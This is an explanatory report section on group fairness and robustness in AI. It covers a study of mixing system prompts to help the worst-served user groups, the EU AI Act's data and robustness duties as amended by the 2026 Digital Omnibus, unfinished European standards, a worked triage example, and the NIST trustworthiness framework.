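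Developers who cannot retrain a model can still change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question. They normally choose the prompt that gives the best answers on average. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead applied the idea behind group DRO to this choice.

The researchers used 60 questions about health and 60 about personal finance, which they wrote or took from an existing benchmark, and phrased each question in 24 ways. The finance phrasings varied in language (English or Chinese), the user's apparent knowledge of finance, the user's wealth, and whether the question was direct, confused or based on a misconception. A language model scored the answers under 55 system prompts for missing substance, completeness and practical usefulness, with lower scores for better answers.

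Instead of picking one prompt, their method gives each prompt a probability and draws one for every question. It looks for the probabilities that minimise

the highest value, over all groups and measures, of p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p₅₅L₅₅

where p₁ is the probability of the first prompt and L₁ is its average score for that group and measure. The overall average may be at most 0.5% worse than with the best single prompt.

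A random mixture of prompts can give the worse-off group a better expected score than any single prompt. Suppose lower scores are better, and prompt A scores 1 for experienced users and 3 for beginners, while prompt B does the reverse. Either prompt alone leaves one group with a score of 3. Choosing each prompt with probability one half gives both groups an expected score of 2. However, a beginner who asks only one question still gets an answer that scores either 1 or 3, so the groups are equal only on average.

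Xu and colleagues tested the method with five models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Gemma 4, on questions they had not used to choose the probabilities. Compared with using none of the 55 prompts, scores improved by 13.1% on average and by 13.7% for the worst combination of group and measure. These improvements are almost the same, so the gap between the worst-served group and the average shrank only roughly in proportion to the scores. Most of the benefit apparently came from having a good system prompt at all. But the mixture beat single-prompt methods on the weakest quarter of combinations in all ten pairings of model and subject, with almost no loss of average quality.

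## The EU AI Act and trust in systems that must be fair and robust

The developers in the earlier cases could decide whether to test a model on older patients or in a second hospital. The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, will soon make some of this testing a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants. Others, such as many medical devices, are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is the deployer.

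The Act deals with bias mainly in Article 10, which is about data, and with robustness in Article 15, which is about performance.

### Data that fit the people and the place

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The data that providers use for training and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. (The Commission's summary above the text, which is not binding, leaves out the qualifications and simply says that the data must be free of errors.)

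Providers have to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the makers of the health-cost algorithm would have had to state that they were using cost to represent need, which might have prompted somebody to check whether it did.

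Article 10 also addresses distribution shift, though it does not use the term. The data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider that trains a skin model on American patients and sells it in Spain therefore has to consider how the two populations and their photographs differ.

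### Performance that lasts

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as currently worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the measure they used, in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within itself or its environment.

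*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that researchers often use "non-adversarial robustness" for the effects of distribution shift, and gives a hospital's new X-ray machine as an example. If courts read Article 15 that way, a provider would have to prepare for such a change. The article covers deliberately altered inputs in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity.

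### Where the two duties meet

Both articles cover feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The examination for bias under Article 10 must pay particular attention to the same risk. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a loop of this kind, in which badly served users leave and the next training set contains fewer of them.

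The rule in Article 15 covers only systems that continue to learn. A company that sells a fixed model and replaces it with a retrained one every year could argue that the rule does not apply, but it would still have to examine the new training data under Article 10.

Elsewhere, the Act mostly treats fairness and robustness separately. Article 10 regulates data, but a model trained on representative data can still have a large performance gap between groups. Article 15 regulates performance, but its consistency requirement does not mention groups. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include its accuracy for those groups. A provider therefore has to measure accuracy by group, but no provision limits the gap or requires it to stay the same when the data change.

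Articles 10 and 15 set no numerical limits. They use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", and under Article 15 the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Choosing one limit for every system would be hard. In the clinic example, a strict limit on the gap in missed diagnoses would have ruled out the calibrated model, while a strict limit on the calibration gap would have ruled out the model with equal error rates. But without a limit, a provider can choose the measure on which its model looks best.

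### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a provider must know or estimate who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or sex. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias.

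The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it, from 27 July 2026, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had proposed relaxing the condition that the processing be strictly necessary, but the lawmakers kept it.

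Anyone who relies on the exception must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The speech tests illustrate one way to do this, since those using synthetic children's voices missed most of the errors that a recogniser made on real children. Users of the exception must also secure the data, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

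Deleting the ethnicity data makes it harder to repeat the test. A provider that corrects a gap in one country will need new data to find out whether the correction works in another. The rules also forbid passing the data to other parties, so a hospital could not send its labelled records to the provider. But the hospital can now use the exception to calculate error rates itself, and could probably share those rates as long as they identify nobody. The wider exception may therefore help most with failures that appear only after a system is moved to a new setting, although it does not require hospitals to test for them.

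### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the readiness of this support, but the final law sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

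Standards matter because the Act is so general. A European standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider who follows it is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the main standards projects. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished, but those on bias (prEN 18283), dataset quality (prEN 18284), cybersecurity and measuring the accuracy of computer vision were still in development. The list contains no European standard for robustness in general, although international bodies have published a series on the robustness of neural networks. CEN's catalogue entry for EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), described the standard as not harmonised under the AI Act, so it did not yet give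 providers legal protection.

The bias standard could supply some of the detail that the Act lacks. But in June 2025 Davenport, who leads the data working group in the committee that writes these standards, was still inviting help with the standard's measures of bias (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025). The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists the unfinished standards on bias and datasets as part of the future basis for good practice.

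In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work. If national members respond positively to a draft, it can skip the final vote, and the two bodies will deal with any comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. Skipping the vote saves time, but the first edition of a standard may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

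### A triage tool sold to a second country

Suppose a company develops a tool that rates emergency patients as urgent or not urgent. It trains and tests the tool in country A, then sells it to hospitals in country B, also in the EU. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the duties would apply from December 2027. (If the tool is also a medical device, it may come under Annex I as well. For such products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.)

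The table shows how many urgent patients the tool wrongly rates as not urgent.

| Age | Urgent patients in each country | Missed in A | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 64 (8%) |
| 65 and over | 200 | 20 (10%) | 36 (18%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The tool misses 10% of urgent patients in both countries, so its average performance is consistent. But in country B a gap of ten percentage points has opened between the age groups, much as happened when the X-ray and skin models were moved to new settings.

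No test can prove that the company complies, because the Act doesn't set a passing score. The following tests would be good evidence, though each could miss something.

| Test | Article | Failure that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the ages, illnesses and equipment in the data with those in country B | 10 | The same symptoms indicate a different risk in country B |
| Check the "urgent" label against what later happened to patients | 10 | Some patients never reached a hospital, so they are in neither set of records |
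| Measure missed urgent cases by group on records from country B | 10, 13 | The tool fails a group that nobody thought to define |
| Repeat the test with missing values, new equipment and later months | 15 | The average holds while one group's results get worse |
| Check whether the tool's ratings affect the records used to retrain it | 10, 15 | Patients rated not urgent get fewer tests, so their illnesses go unrecorded |

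The third test would find the gap in this example if the company used enough patients. With 200 older urgent patients, the margin of error on the 18% is about 5 points. A sample of 100 urgent patients with a representative mix of ages would contain only 20 older ones, and the margin would be roughly 17 points, too wide to distinguish 18% from 10%. To check fairness, the company would need to include extra older patients and then weight the results to calculate the average.

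A further weakness is that, under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet the rule about its setting if the provider trained and tested it on data from that setting. Training and testing on data from country B would satisfy this presumption whatever the test results were, although the company would still have to deal with any bias it found.

The timing of the first sale could matter more than any of the tests. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that the provider can go on selling further units of the same model without meeting the new requirements. If the company first sells the tool in country A in November 2027, it could apparently sell the same tool to country B in 2029 without complying with Articles 10 and 15. (Systems intended for public authorities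 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

This exemption depends on whether the design changes, but the gap in the example comes from a change in the patients. The exemption could even discourage the company from fixing the problem, because retraining the tool on patients from country B might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply.

### Reliability and fairness in the NIST framework

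Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the quality that would justify that reliance. Legal compliance does not guarantee that people will trust a system, and they may trust one that is not trustworthy. Trust and trustworthiness can also differ for a single group. For example, older patients in country B may trust the triage tool because it performs well on average, even if it performs poorly for them.

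The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for making AI trustworthy. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is that a system is valid and reliable, and the last is that it is "fair with harmful bias managed". The other five concern safety, security, accountability, explainability and privacy. Robustness falls under the first characteristic, and disparities between groups fall mainly under the last.

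NIST defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, and equates it with generalizability. Its guidance on accuracy comes closest to connecting robustness with fairness. The guidance says that developers should test a system on data that represent the conditions of use, and that the results "may include disaggregation" for different segments of the data, which makes separate results optional. NIST also warns that a system can have somewhat balanced predictions across groups and still be unfair, for instance because people with disabilities cannot use it.

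The NIST framework treats trade-offs as normal. Accuracy can be in tension with robustness, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. The EU's Article 4a deals with a related conflict, since its privacy safeguards limit the data available for finding bias. NIST does not give a general rule for resolving such conflicts. It says that measurements can reveal a trade-off, but that the choice of how to handle it depends on the values at stake and needs to be justified openly.

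NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This resembles the worst-group objective, with characteristics in place of groups. It is hard to reconcile with the advice to balance characteristics, because balancing sometimes allows more reliability to make up for unfairness, which is impossible if the weakest characteristic sets the limit.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that the White House, in a July 2025 plan, instructed the institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

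### How people respond to errors

NIST expects that making systems more trustworthy will "in turn, cultivate public trust". This is a prediction about people's behaviour, so tests of a model's error rates cannot confirm or refute it. The framework's summary cites no experiment to support it.

Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete experiment offers only a little indirect evidence about trust, because it measured satisfaction and willingness to use a system, and the participants typed in assigned dialects that were not necessarily their own. This is not enough to estimate how much trust people lose when they learn of errors, or whether they lose more when the errors affect people like them.

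Sometimes the right response is to trust a system less. Suppose that in country B the triage tool rates 3,200 younger and 600 older patients as not urgent, but 64 of the younger and 36 of the older patients are in fact urgent. Nurses have time to re-examine 600 patients, and they recognise every urgent case they examine. If they know only the average, they might pick patients at random and would find about 16 of the 100 missed cases. If they know the rates by age, they can examine all 600 older patients and find 36. They find more than twice as many urgent patients with the same amount of work because they trust the tool less where it is less reliable.

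An experiment could test whether people adjust in this way. Researchers could randomly assign nurses to see no error rates, only the average, or the rates by age group, then count how often they overrule the tool for each age group when it is right and when it is wrong. A second experiment could vary whether patients are told that the higher error rate applies to their own age group or another, keeping the average the same. Comparing their responses would distinguish a reaction to errors in general from a reaction to unequal ones.
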